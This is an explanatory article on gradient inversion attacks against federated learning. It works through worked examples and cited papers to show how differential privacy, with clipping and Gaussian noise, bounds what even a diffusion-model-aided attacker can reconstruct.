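# What Differential Privacy Guarantees Against Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Priors

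## Federated learning, leaking gradients and image priors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone or hospital, computes how the model should change to fit its own records, and a central server combines these changes. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who obtains one participant's contribution uses it to reconstruct the photograph or sentence that produced it. Differential privacy is a defence that guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence what others see. In federated learning, this usually involves adding random noise. Attackers can now use image generators that are trained to remove noise.

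McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google for phones, because the text people type and the pictures they take are often too private or too bulky to upload. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, describes a similar problem in medicine, where a health service may have plenty of patients in total but keep their records in many separate systems that cannot easily pool them. Google has since used federated learning to train its keyboard's next-word prediction, and Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, also describe production systems at Apple and Meta.

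### What a client sends, and who can read it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on a training example. The gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one per weight, and it shows which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss.

A federated round starts when the server sends the current weights to a selection of clients. Each client computes the average gradient over its own examples and sends it back. The server averages these gradients, counting clients with more examples more heavily, then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction of that average and starts the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this version FedSGD. In their other version, FedAvg, each client takes several steps locally and returns its changed weights. "Update" can refer to either the gradient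 or the changed weights. After a single step, the change in the weights is the gradient times a known step size, so anyone who has one can compute the other.

*DisAgg* (2026) explains that in the plain protocol, the server receives every update in clear text. Encrypting the connection prevents outsiders from reading the updates, but not the server. Most research on gradient inversion therefore assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the protocol correctly but analyses whatever it receives. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) also considers clients who collude with the server and eavesdroppers on the network. The usual cryptographic defence is secure aggregation, in which clients mask their updates with numbers that cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the total.

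McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote to the same paper that if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights they exchanged might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes the case partly to warn against judging the risk without knowing when the attack works.

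### Reading the input off one linear layer

The leak is easiest to see in a network with a single linear layer that sorts an input x into three classes. For class j, the layer computes a score w_j·x + b_j, where w_j is a row of weights and b_j is a number called the bias. If δ_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to that score, then by the chain rule the gradient for the bias is δ_j and the gradient for the row of weights is δ_j·x. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore recovers x.

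Suppose the input is x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the network gives the three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. With cross-entropy loss, δ_j is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class, so the three values are −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. For the second class, the client sends a weight gradient of (0.12, 0.54, 0.30) and a bias gradient of 0.6. The attacker divides the first by the second and recovers x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The gradients for the first class give the same result. The attacker also learns the label, because only the correct class has a negative δ_j.

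*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) proved that an attacker can reconstruct the input to any fully connected layer from its gradients, wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as at least one derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output is not zero. If the network begins with a fully connected layer, the attacker gets the original image. Most image classifiers have their fully connected layers at the end, where the input is a processed summary of the image.

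Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient no longer recovers the first image when the batch contains a second. If the second image is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), with a δ of 0.2 for the second class, the averaged weight gradient is (0.14, 0.28, 0.20) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4. The quotient is (0.35, 0.70, 0.50), which blends the first and second images in a ratio of three to one. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same blending with real pictures. A malicious server can avoid the blending by altering the model so that each neuron responds to only one image, but clients who inspect the model can notice the change.

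### Matching gradients

For networks where division can't recover the image, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for it instead. The attacker starts with a dummy image of random noise and a random label, and feeds them through the shared model to get a dummy gradient. The attacker then adjusts the pixels and label slightly to reduce the squared distance between this gradient and the client's real one, and repeats the process. After up to 1,200 such steps, the dummy images were almost identical to the private ones. The experimental conditions made the attack easier, though, because the networks had random weights and Zhu and colleagues had replaced some standard components to make the search smooth enough.

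Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to trained, deeper networks. They compared the directions of the two gradients, ignoring their lengths, and recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network. The results depended heavily on the picture. A picture of two fish was reconstructed clearly, but almost nothing usable was recovered from one of a black swan.

Three scores recur in this literature. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

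PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel and higher is better: 20 dB means a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range. On a small untrained network, plain distance matching averaged 46 dB in the tests by Geiping and colleagues, an error of about half a per cent. On a trained ResNet, a common type of deep image network, it fell to 7 dB, which is useless, and their own method reached 14 dB.

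The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)),

averaged over all windows, with small constants k₁ and k₂ to prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal representations. Here 0 means identical, and lower is better.

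None of these three scores measures privacy. In experiments by Valadi and colleagues, reconstructions with a recognisable subject had an SSIM of 0.054 on one network, while a picture with only faint traces of the right colours had an SSIM of 0.343 on another, because SSIM also rises when the overall colour matches. They therefore judged the reconstructions by eye as well. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) also doubt that the usual scores follow human perception, and prefer a newer one, DreamSim.

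### Why one gradient can fit many images

A client with a batch of 64 images sends one averaged gradient, from which the attacker has to recover 64 times as many pixels as for a single image. The order of the images doesn't affect the average, so a batch of N images has N! equally good solutions, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this made their search harder. Even a single image may not be uniquely determined by its gradient. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found "twin data", different inputs with exactly the same gradient, even in large models.

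Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of batch size times resolution. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped search landscape, which deep networks do not have, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The attack did worse on one image in a 50-layer ResNet than on 64 images in an 18-layer one. Images of the same class are also hard to tell apart. When two images in a batch shared a label, the gradient of one of them had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the gradient of the whole batch, and this rose to 0.95 when four images shared a label.

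Geiping and colleagues concluded in 2020 that deep networks are as vulnerable as shallow ones. Later tests mostly contradict this. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern image classifiers, one image at a time and with the label given, and got a partly recognisable picture from only one. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) also find that the threat to practical systems is limited. But Valadi and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use a trained image model.

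### What an image prior adds

A prior is what the attacker knows about the target image before seeing the gradient, written as a probability distribution over possible images. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the gradient is proportional to the probability of the gradient given the image, times the image's prior probability. When many images explain the gradient equally well, the most probable one is therefore the one with the highest prior probability.

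The simplest priors encode only that photographs are smooth, with no information about particular subjects such as faces or fish. Geiping and colleagues added one such prior, a total-variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore higher for speckled images.

Jeon and colleagues used a much stronger image prior, a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a short code into an image and is trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, while the code for a typical generator has 8,192, or only 100 in an older design. The attacker searches among the codes, nearly all of which yield a plausible picture, and then fine-tunes the generator to fit the gradient. Compared with the smoothness penalty, this raised PSNR from 13.8 to 15.6 dB and SSIM from 0.25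 to 0.39, and lowered LPIPS from 0.44 to 0.30, on batches of four small photographs. Guo and colleagues caution that without the fine-tuning, such a generator returns images that resemble the original in content but do not reproduce it.

Diffusion models are the current version of the idea. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) gave them their best-known form, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the principle behind their training back to at least 2011. The developer takes a clean training image, picks a noise level at random and adds Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a bell curve for each pixel. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and estimates the noise. The developer then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between its estimate and the noise that was added. After millions of repetitions, the network can clean images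 at any noise level, from a light grain to near-total static. To generate a new picture, the user starts from pure static and applies the model's denoisers in sequence, each removing a little noise, until a clean image remains, as *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes.

When a diffusion model turns pure static into a picture, everything in the picture comes from the training data. If the input is an image with light noise, the input determines most of the result, but with heavy noise the network minimizes squared error by outputting the average of all the images that could have been under the noise, weighted by how common they were in training. An attacker who uses a diffusion model as a prior also gets an image that combines evidence from the gradient with what the model learned in training, and the image doesn't show how much came from each. *Exploring User-level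 Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed one representative face from the gradient of 30 photographs of the same person. A face detector found a face in every reconstruction and in 95 per cent of the real photographs, but the reconstructions resembled the person less than the person's own photographs resembled one another.

### Noise chosen by eye and noise with a guarantee

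Zhu and colleagues tested noise as a defence by adding Gaussian noise of four strengths to the gradients. The recovered images were still recognisable at variances of 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.01 the attack failed, but the model's accuracy dropped from 76 to 45 per cent, and at 0.1 the model was useless. They judged the noise by eye and against only one attack, so a better attack may succeed where this one failed. They also didn't limit the size of the gradient, which affects how much the noise hides. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, which swamps a gradient of length 0.05 but hardly changes one of length 50.

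Differential privacy starts from a definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (unrelated to the δ_j of the linear layer). Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. To meet the definition, the developer first caps the length of each record's gradient. This fixes the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the released quantity. The developer then sets the noise in proportion to the sensitivity. Noise set this way is called calibrated, and it is calculated without reference to any attack.

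A system may be called differentially private whether or not its noise is large enough for a meaningful formal guarantee. Daly and colleagues report more than thirty Google keyboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The same review describes text-selection models to which clients added noise under the name "distributed differential privacy". That noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and Google checked the protection only by testing.

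The linear layer example shows how noise disrupts the attack. The client's gradient values for the second class were 0.12, 0.54 and 0.30 for the weights and 0.6 for the bias. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds, say, 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and −1.1 to them, dividing the noisy weight values by the noisy bias value gives (−2.04, −0.28, −1.00). This is not an image, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A diffusion model, however, is trained to turn an input with Gaussian noise into a clean, plausible picture, which raises the question of whether it could also remove the noise added to gradients.

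## How clipping and Gaussian noise produce a privacy guarantee

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the usual way to train a neural network with a privacy guarantee. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form that most software still follows. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each record i separately.
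2. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ is more than a fixed clipping norm C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone. As a formula, clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise from N(0, σ²C²I), which means an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σC for every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Release the noisy sum and use it to update the weights.

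Developers usually divide the noisy sum by a fixed batch size. This shrinks the gradients and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't affect privacy. In federated learning, either the clients or the server can add the noise. This choice affects who sees the gradients before noise is added, but the calculation is the same.

The linear layer in the earlier example still leaks its input if the gradient is only clipped. The client's whole gradient, including the weights and biases of all three classes, has a length of 1.34. If C = 1, clipping multiplies every entry by 0.74, so the entries for the second class go from 0.12, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.6 to about 0.09, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.45. Dividing the weight entries by the bias entry still gives the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), apart from rounding, because clipping changes only the length of the gradient. Hiding the input therefore requires noise, and clipping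 makes it possible to calculate how well the noise hides it.

### Why the noise needs clipping

Abadi and colleagues note that nothing limits the size of a gradient in advance. However much noise the developer adds, some possible record has a gradient large enough to stand out. Differential privacy must hold for every possible record, so without a cap on gradient size, the sensitivity is infinite and no finite ε holds at any δ below 1.

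Measuring the longest gradient in the actual data doesn't solve this, because another dataset could contain a longer one, and the measured maximum would reveal something about the record that produced it.

Engineers who clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy can usually clip the average of the whole batch. For privacy, this would require excessive noise, because a single extreme record could reverse the average, and the noise would have to hide a change twice as long as the longest possible average. If the developer instead clips each gradient before summing, one extra record changes the sum by at most C, while the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be up to 1,000C long. Noise that hides one record can therefore leave much of the sum usable.

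### Adding, removing or replacing a record

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, which can be defined in more than one way. If D′ is D with a record added or removed, the sum changes by one clipped gradient, so the sensitivity is C. If D′ is D with one record replaced, the sum loses one clipped gradient and gains another. This change can have a length of up to 2C, which it reaches when both gradients have length C and point in opposite directions.

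Most differential privacy software calculates the guarantee for adding or removing a record, which suits an attacker who wants to know whether someone took part. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who already knows that a person took part and wants to learn what their record contains. If this attacker is choosing between two photographs the person might have contributed, the two possible datasets differ in that one record is replaced. Pradhan and colleagues built pairs of test records with opposing gradients and measured how well an attacker could tell which one was in the training data. The leak exceeded the guarantee for adding or removing a record but was consistent with the guarantee for replacing one.

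The same σ can mean different amounts of noise in different papers. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines σ as the noise's standard deviation divided by the sensitivity, which it computes by default for replacing one example. If gradients are clipped to C, σ = 1 then means a standard deviation of up to 2C in each coordinate. In DP-SGD as Abadi and colleagues wrote it, σ = 1 means a standard deviation of C.

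### Telling two Gaussians apart

An attacker called the informed adversary knows the training algorithm, everything released and every training record except the target. In a round that uses every record, the attacker can compute the clipped gradients of all the other records and subtract them from the release. What remains is the noise, plus the target's clipped gradient v if the target took part.

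The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the components at right angles to v have the same distribution in both cases and are no help. Only the component along v matters. Dividing it by σC gives a single number, drawn from N(0, 1) if the target is absent and from N(‖v‖/(σC), 1) if it is present. Since ‖v‖ is at most C, the centres of these two bell curves are at most

μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ

apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a definition of privacy on this comparison. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling D from D′ by its output is never easier than telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) by a single draw.

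The calculation does not depend on the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, C = 1 and σ = 4.84, the noise vector is about 4,840 long, thousands of times longer than any clipped gradient, so the released gradient looks like pure noise. But an attacker who knows which direction to check faces noise with a standard deviation of only 4.84 in that direction, against a signal of up to 1.

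The value 4.84 comes from an older formula, which Abadi and colleagues take from a textbook by Dwork and Roth, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*:

standard deviation = sensitivity · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With a sensitivity of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives 4.84, so μ = 0.21 after one full-batch round (one that uses every record). If the target is equally likely to be in the data or not, the attacker does best by choosing whichever centre is nearer to the observed number. That guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from N(0, 1) is below t. For μ = 0.21 this is 54 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

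### From μ to ε and δ

To express μ in the usual parameters, compare how likely an observed number z is under the two bell curves. The density of N(μ, 1) divided by the density of N(0, 1) is e^(μz − μ²/2), and this is greater than e^ε exactly when z > ε/μ + μ/2. Those values of z form the worst possible set S in the definition of differential privacy. The smallest δ that works is therefore the probability of that set under N(μ, 1), minus e^ε times its probability under N(0, 1):

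δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

This conversion is exact. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proved that Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least this large. For μ = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the solution is ε = 0.75. The older formula was set for ε = 1, which needs a σ of only about 3.7, so it adds more noise than necessary.

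For large ε, the older formula gives too little noise. Its proof covers only ε below 1, and Balle and Wang showed that it can't be extended to all larger values. The formula makes the noise shrink in proportion to 1/ε, but for large ε the noise needed shrinks no faster than 1/√ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives enough noise up to an ε of about 8. For a target ε of 10, it gives a standard deviation of 0.48 at a sensitivity of 1, and the exact ε for that noise is 10.4. For a target of 24.5, the exact ε is 33.7. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, a 2019 review, found that many studies had used the formula where it doesn't give the privacy they reported.

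Each μ corresponds to a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so a single reported ε is hard to interpret. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). They recommend reporting μ instead. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) objects that μ can be a loose summary when the noise isn't Gaussian, but agrees that a developer can make ε look smaller by choosing a convenient δ.

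### What many rounds add up to

Training takes many rounds, each with fresh noise. After T rounds, the attacker has T numbers instead of one, and the target can shift each of them by up to 1/σ. The two possible centres are then points in T-dimensional space, and by Pythagoras the distance between them is at most √(T · 1/σ²), so

μ = √T/σ.

Dong and colleagues proved that this holds even though the weights in each round depend on what earlier rounds released. The table below gives the figures for C = 1, σ = 4.84 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column is for replacing a record, which doubles μ.

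| Full-batch rounds | μ | Exact ε | Best guess whether the target took part | Exact ε if a record is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 54% correct | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 10.4 | 85% correct | 25.5 |
| 600 | 5.06 | 33.7 | 99.4% correct | 94 |

The simplest way to combine rounds is to add their values of ε and δ. For 100 rounds this gives ε = 75 and δ = 0.001, a far weaker guarantee than the exact result, because adding does not account for how unlikely the noise is to help the attacker in every round.

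Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 "basically non-private", while Pillutla and colleagues consider the protection at 1 reasonably good. By either standard, one round is private and 600 rounds are not. But these judgements concern an attacker who only has to answer a yes-or-no question. Reconstructing an unknown image is usually much harder, so a μ too large to stop that attacker can still make reconstruction unlikely.

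### What random sampling gains

Most training runs use only a random sample of the records in each round, which helps protect privacy. Dong and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that decides whether a record is used. Half the time, the record is left out and can't be leaked.

In an example by Abadi and colleagues, σ is 4 and each of 10,000 rounds includes each record with a probability of 1 per cent. They calculate an ε of about 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If every round used every record, μ would be √10,000/4 = 25 and ε would be about 418. Part of this difference arises because each record is used less often. A record is in about 100 of the rounds, and if it were in exactly 100 rounds known to the attacker, μ would be 2.5 and ε would be 13.2. The further drop from 13.2 to 1.26 depends on the attacker not knowing which rounds included the record.

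With sampling, the release is a mixture of rounds with and without the target, so the attacker is no longer distinguishing between two simple Gaussians. The formula √T/σ doesn't apply, and developers calculate ε numerically with software called a privacy accountant. The result is often still close to a Gaussian guarantee. Gomez and colleagues examined a training run with σ = 9.4 and 2,000 rounds, each using about a third of the records. Its guarantee almost exactly matched a Gaussian guarantee with μ = 1.57, whereas using every record in every round would have given μ = 4.76.

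The ε computed by the privacy accountant is correct only if the developer uses the sampling method assumed in the analysis. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each round independently. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and works through it in batches of equal size, as *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) documents, and developers then report the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scalable DP-SGD* that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than Poisson sampling over several passes through the data.

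Sampling also can't make up for very little noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derived a minimum σ of 1/√(2 ln M) for one shuffled pass with M batches. For 10,000 batches, the minimum is 0.23. If σ is lower, an attacker can in the worst case guess whether a record was present with at least about 73 per cent accuracy.

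### Why a denoiser leaves the guarantee unchanged

An attacker doesn't have to look at the noisy gradient directly and can feed it into any program h, such as an optimiser or a diffusion model. Suppose first that h makes no random choices. For any set S of images, let B be the set of all releases that h turns into an image in S. Then h(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in B, and the definition of differential privacy already applies to B:

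Pr[h(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ B] + δ = e^ε · Pr[h(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If h makes random choices, as most diffusion models do, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices, and therefore also on average. This completes the proof of what is known as the post-processing property. Dong and colleagues proved the same property for μ.

The proof does not depend on the size of h, its running time or the number of images in its training set. It requires only that h has no access to the private records except through the release. A denoiser trained on independent data meets this condition, however powerful it is. Training it on the clients' unprotected gradients may break the condition, but then the leak comes from those gradients. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use information theory to reach a matching conclusion, that no reconstruction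 can carry more information about a record than the attacker already had in the release and the other records.

Balle and Wang recommended that people who publish private statistics denoise them first, which makes the statistics more accurate without weakening the privacy guarantee. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) point out in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that the guarantee also covers the finished model, because its weights are calculated from the noisy gradients.

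Post-processing doesn't strengthen a weak guarantee. After the 600 rounds shown in the table, the release can reveal a great deal. The guarantee limits what any attack can extract, but a particular attack may fall far short of that limit, and a better denoiser can bring it closer.

It may still seem odd that a diffusion model can't undo Gaussian noise when removing Gaussian noise is what it was trained to do. A calculation with one number shows why. Suppose the attacker wants to know one coordinate of the target's clipped gradient. Over plausible images, this coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker sees it with noise of standard deviation 4.84. Balle and Wang give the denoiser with the smallest expected squared error for this case. It multiplies the observed value by

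0.5² / (0.5² + 4.84²) = 0.011,

so it keeps about 1 per cent of what the attacker saw. The expected squared error falls from 23.4 to 0.247, which looks like a great success, since 99 per cent of the error is gone. But an attacker who had never seen the release and simply guessed 0 would have an expected squared error of 0.25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing what is typical, and almost none from the target.

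Many diffusion models draw one plausible value instead of returning the average. Their output looks more realistic, but in this example the expected squared error doubles to almost 0.5, because the detail they fill in varies independently of the detail that was lost.

The denoiser relies more on the release when there is less noise. If the coordinate stayed the same for 100 rounds, the attacker could average the releases to reduce the noise to 0.48, and the best denoiser would keep 52 per cent of that average. After 600 rounds it would keep 86 per cent. The reconstruction would then contain real detail about the target, but that detail was already in the releases, and μ = 5.06 accounts for it.

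## How much the guarantee limits the chance of a successful reconstruction

Even when the noise is too weak to hide whether a client trained on a photograph, it can still hide what the photograph shows. How well it does this depends on how many images the attacker considers possible and how closely a reconstruction must match the photograph to count as successful.

### What counts as success

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, put this into a definition called reconstruction robustness. The target Z comes from the attacker's prior π. An error measure ℓ compares the target with the attacker's guess, and the guess succeeds if its error is no more than a threshold η. Let D₋ be all the training records except the target. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every D₋ and every attack R,

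Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The attack R can be any program, including a diffusion model, run by an informed adversary who also knows π. The probability is taken over both the draw of the target and the noise, so γ limits the attack's average success rate across targets. The success rate can exceed γ for some images if it is low enough for others to keep the average at or below γ.

The error measure ℓ can be mean squared error, LPIPS, or whether the attacker got a single fact right. For example, a legible licence plate in a reconstructed photograph of a car may breach the owner's privacy even if the background is wrong. Balle and colleagues therefore treat the choice of ℓ and the error threshold η as a policy question about the smallest leak that would do someone significant harm.

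Even with infinite noise, an attacker can still guess. The best guess without the release is the image z₀ that would count as a success for the largest share of possible targets, and its chance of success is

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

No amount of noise can push γ below κ, because noise can't remove what the attacker already knew, so a limit on reconstruction has to include κ. If the attacker has a shortlist of ten equally likely images, κ is 0.1. If the attacker wants only the four digits of a licence plate and knows nothing about them, κ is 1 in 10,000, however many pixels the picture has. A looser threshold also raises κ. If one blurred, average-looking face would count as a reconstruction of one in five people, κ is at least 0.2.

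A high success rate in an experiment may therefore come mostly from a high κ. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this point about tests in which the attacker chooses only from a restricted set of images, and says the baseline guess must come from the same set.

For realistic priors, κ can be hard to measure. Hayes and colleagues show how to estimate it from samples of the prior, such as pictures from an image generator. The analyst finds the guess that succeeds for the largest share of the samples, then adds a margin for sampling error to that share. By their formula, about 14,000 samples are enough to estimate a κ of 0.1 to within roughly 10 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A κ of one in a million requires 1.4 billion samples.

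### Deriving the limit

The proof runs the same attack on a release from training without the target and on one from training with it.

If the client trains without the target Z, the release contains no information about Z, so whatever image R produces, the chance that Z is within η of it is at most κ. For each possible target z, let κ_z be the chance that R produces an image within η of z when z took no part in training. The average of κ_z over the prior is at most κ.

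Let E be the set of releases from which R successfully reconstructs z. An attacker could test whether the client trained with z by answering "yes" whenever the release falls in E. The test's false-alarm rate when z is absent is κ_z, and its hit rate when z is present is R's success rate on z. That success rate therefore can't exceed the highest hit rate of any test with a false-alarm rate of κ_z.

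For clipped gradients with Gaussian noise, no such test does better than one that tells N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) by a single number. The best test answers "yes" when the number is above a cut-off t, by a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A false-alarm rate of κ_z requires t = −Φ⁻¹(κ_z), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A draw from N(μ, 1) exceeds t with probability Φ(μ − t), so the success rate on z is at most

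G(κ_z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ_z) + μ).

The last step averages over targets. The function G rises with κ_z but its slope, e^(−μΦ⁻¹(κ_z) − μ²/2), keeps falling, which makes G concave. For a concave function, the average of the values is never more than the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The average success rate is therefore at most G(κ), which gives

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

Because the bound is concave, an attacker can't gain by concentrating on a few targets. Suppose there are ten equally likely images and μ is 2.07, the value reached after 100 rounds with σ = 4.84. Suppose also that, without seeing the release, an attack would choose each of five images 20 per cent of the time and never choose the other five. With the release, it succeeds at most 89 per cent of the time on the first five and never on the rest, so its average is at most 44 per cent. The limit for an attack that treats all ten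 images equally is 78 per cent.

Hayes and colleagues proved the general result for DP-SGD and estimated γ by simulation. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the closed formula for Gaussian noise, including repeated rounds.

The μ in this formula is √T/σ, the value for adding a record, even though the attacker already knows the record was used and only wants its content. This value applies because the proof compares every candidate with the same reference, a release without the target. With two equally likely photographs, κ is 0.5 and the formula gives Φ(μ). If the photographs' gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions, their noisy releases have centres 2μ apart, and the best guess between them is also right with probability Φ(μ). So the formula already accounts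 for the doubled distance for replacing a record, and an attacker can reach the limit exactly in this case.

### The limit in numbers

The table applies the formula to the running example, with σ = 4.84 and every record used in every round. The last two columns give an older limit that Balle and colleagues derived from Rényi differential privacy. That definition bounds an average of powers of the likelihood ratio between two releases.

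| κ | γ after 1 round | γ after 100 rounds | γ after 600 rounds | Rényi limit, 100 rounds | Rényi limit, 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.9999 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00022 | 0.049 | 0.91 | 0.084 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 0.62 | 0.0062 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.024 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.060 |

One round hardly helps any of these attackers. After 100 rounds, the attacker who started with a one-in-a-million chance may be 3,600 times more likely to succeed, but still fails at least 99.6 per cent of the time. An attacker with a shortlist of ten images can pick the right one in more than three out of four cases after the same 100 rounds.

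The limit γ reaches one half when μ = −Φ⁻¹(κ). In the running example, this happens after 39 rounds for κ = 0.1, about 530 for κ = 10⁻⁶ and about 1,160 for κ = 10⁻¹². Lowering κ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² makes the target a million times harder to guess, but only about doubles the number of rounds before γ reaches one half.

In the same notation, the Rényi limit is exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − μ/√2)²), and it becomes 1 once μ/√2 exceeds √ln(1/κ). This limit is correct but higher than necessary, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the guarantee offers almost no protection over 100 rounds against the attacker with a shortlist of ten. That attacker must fail at least 22 per cent of the time.

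Kaissis and colleagues show that a single pair of ε and δ gives another valid limit, e^ε · κ + δ. For 100 rounds and a κ of one in a million, this limit is about 0.03, nine times the exact value. For a single round it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, of which δ contributes 10⁻⁵. When targets are very hard to guess, a conventional δ can make this limit much looser than the exact one.

In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) used Fano's inequality, which turns a limit on how much information the release carries into a limit on how often anyone can identify the right candidate. Hayes and colleagues compared this limit with their own for a single round with σ = 1. With ten candidates, the simplest version of the Fano limit allows a success rate of 63 per cent, while theirs allows 39 per cent. With 100 candidates, the figures are 35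 and 9 per cent. Other results, such as the one by Bourne and Allison, limit the average error instead of the chance of success.

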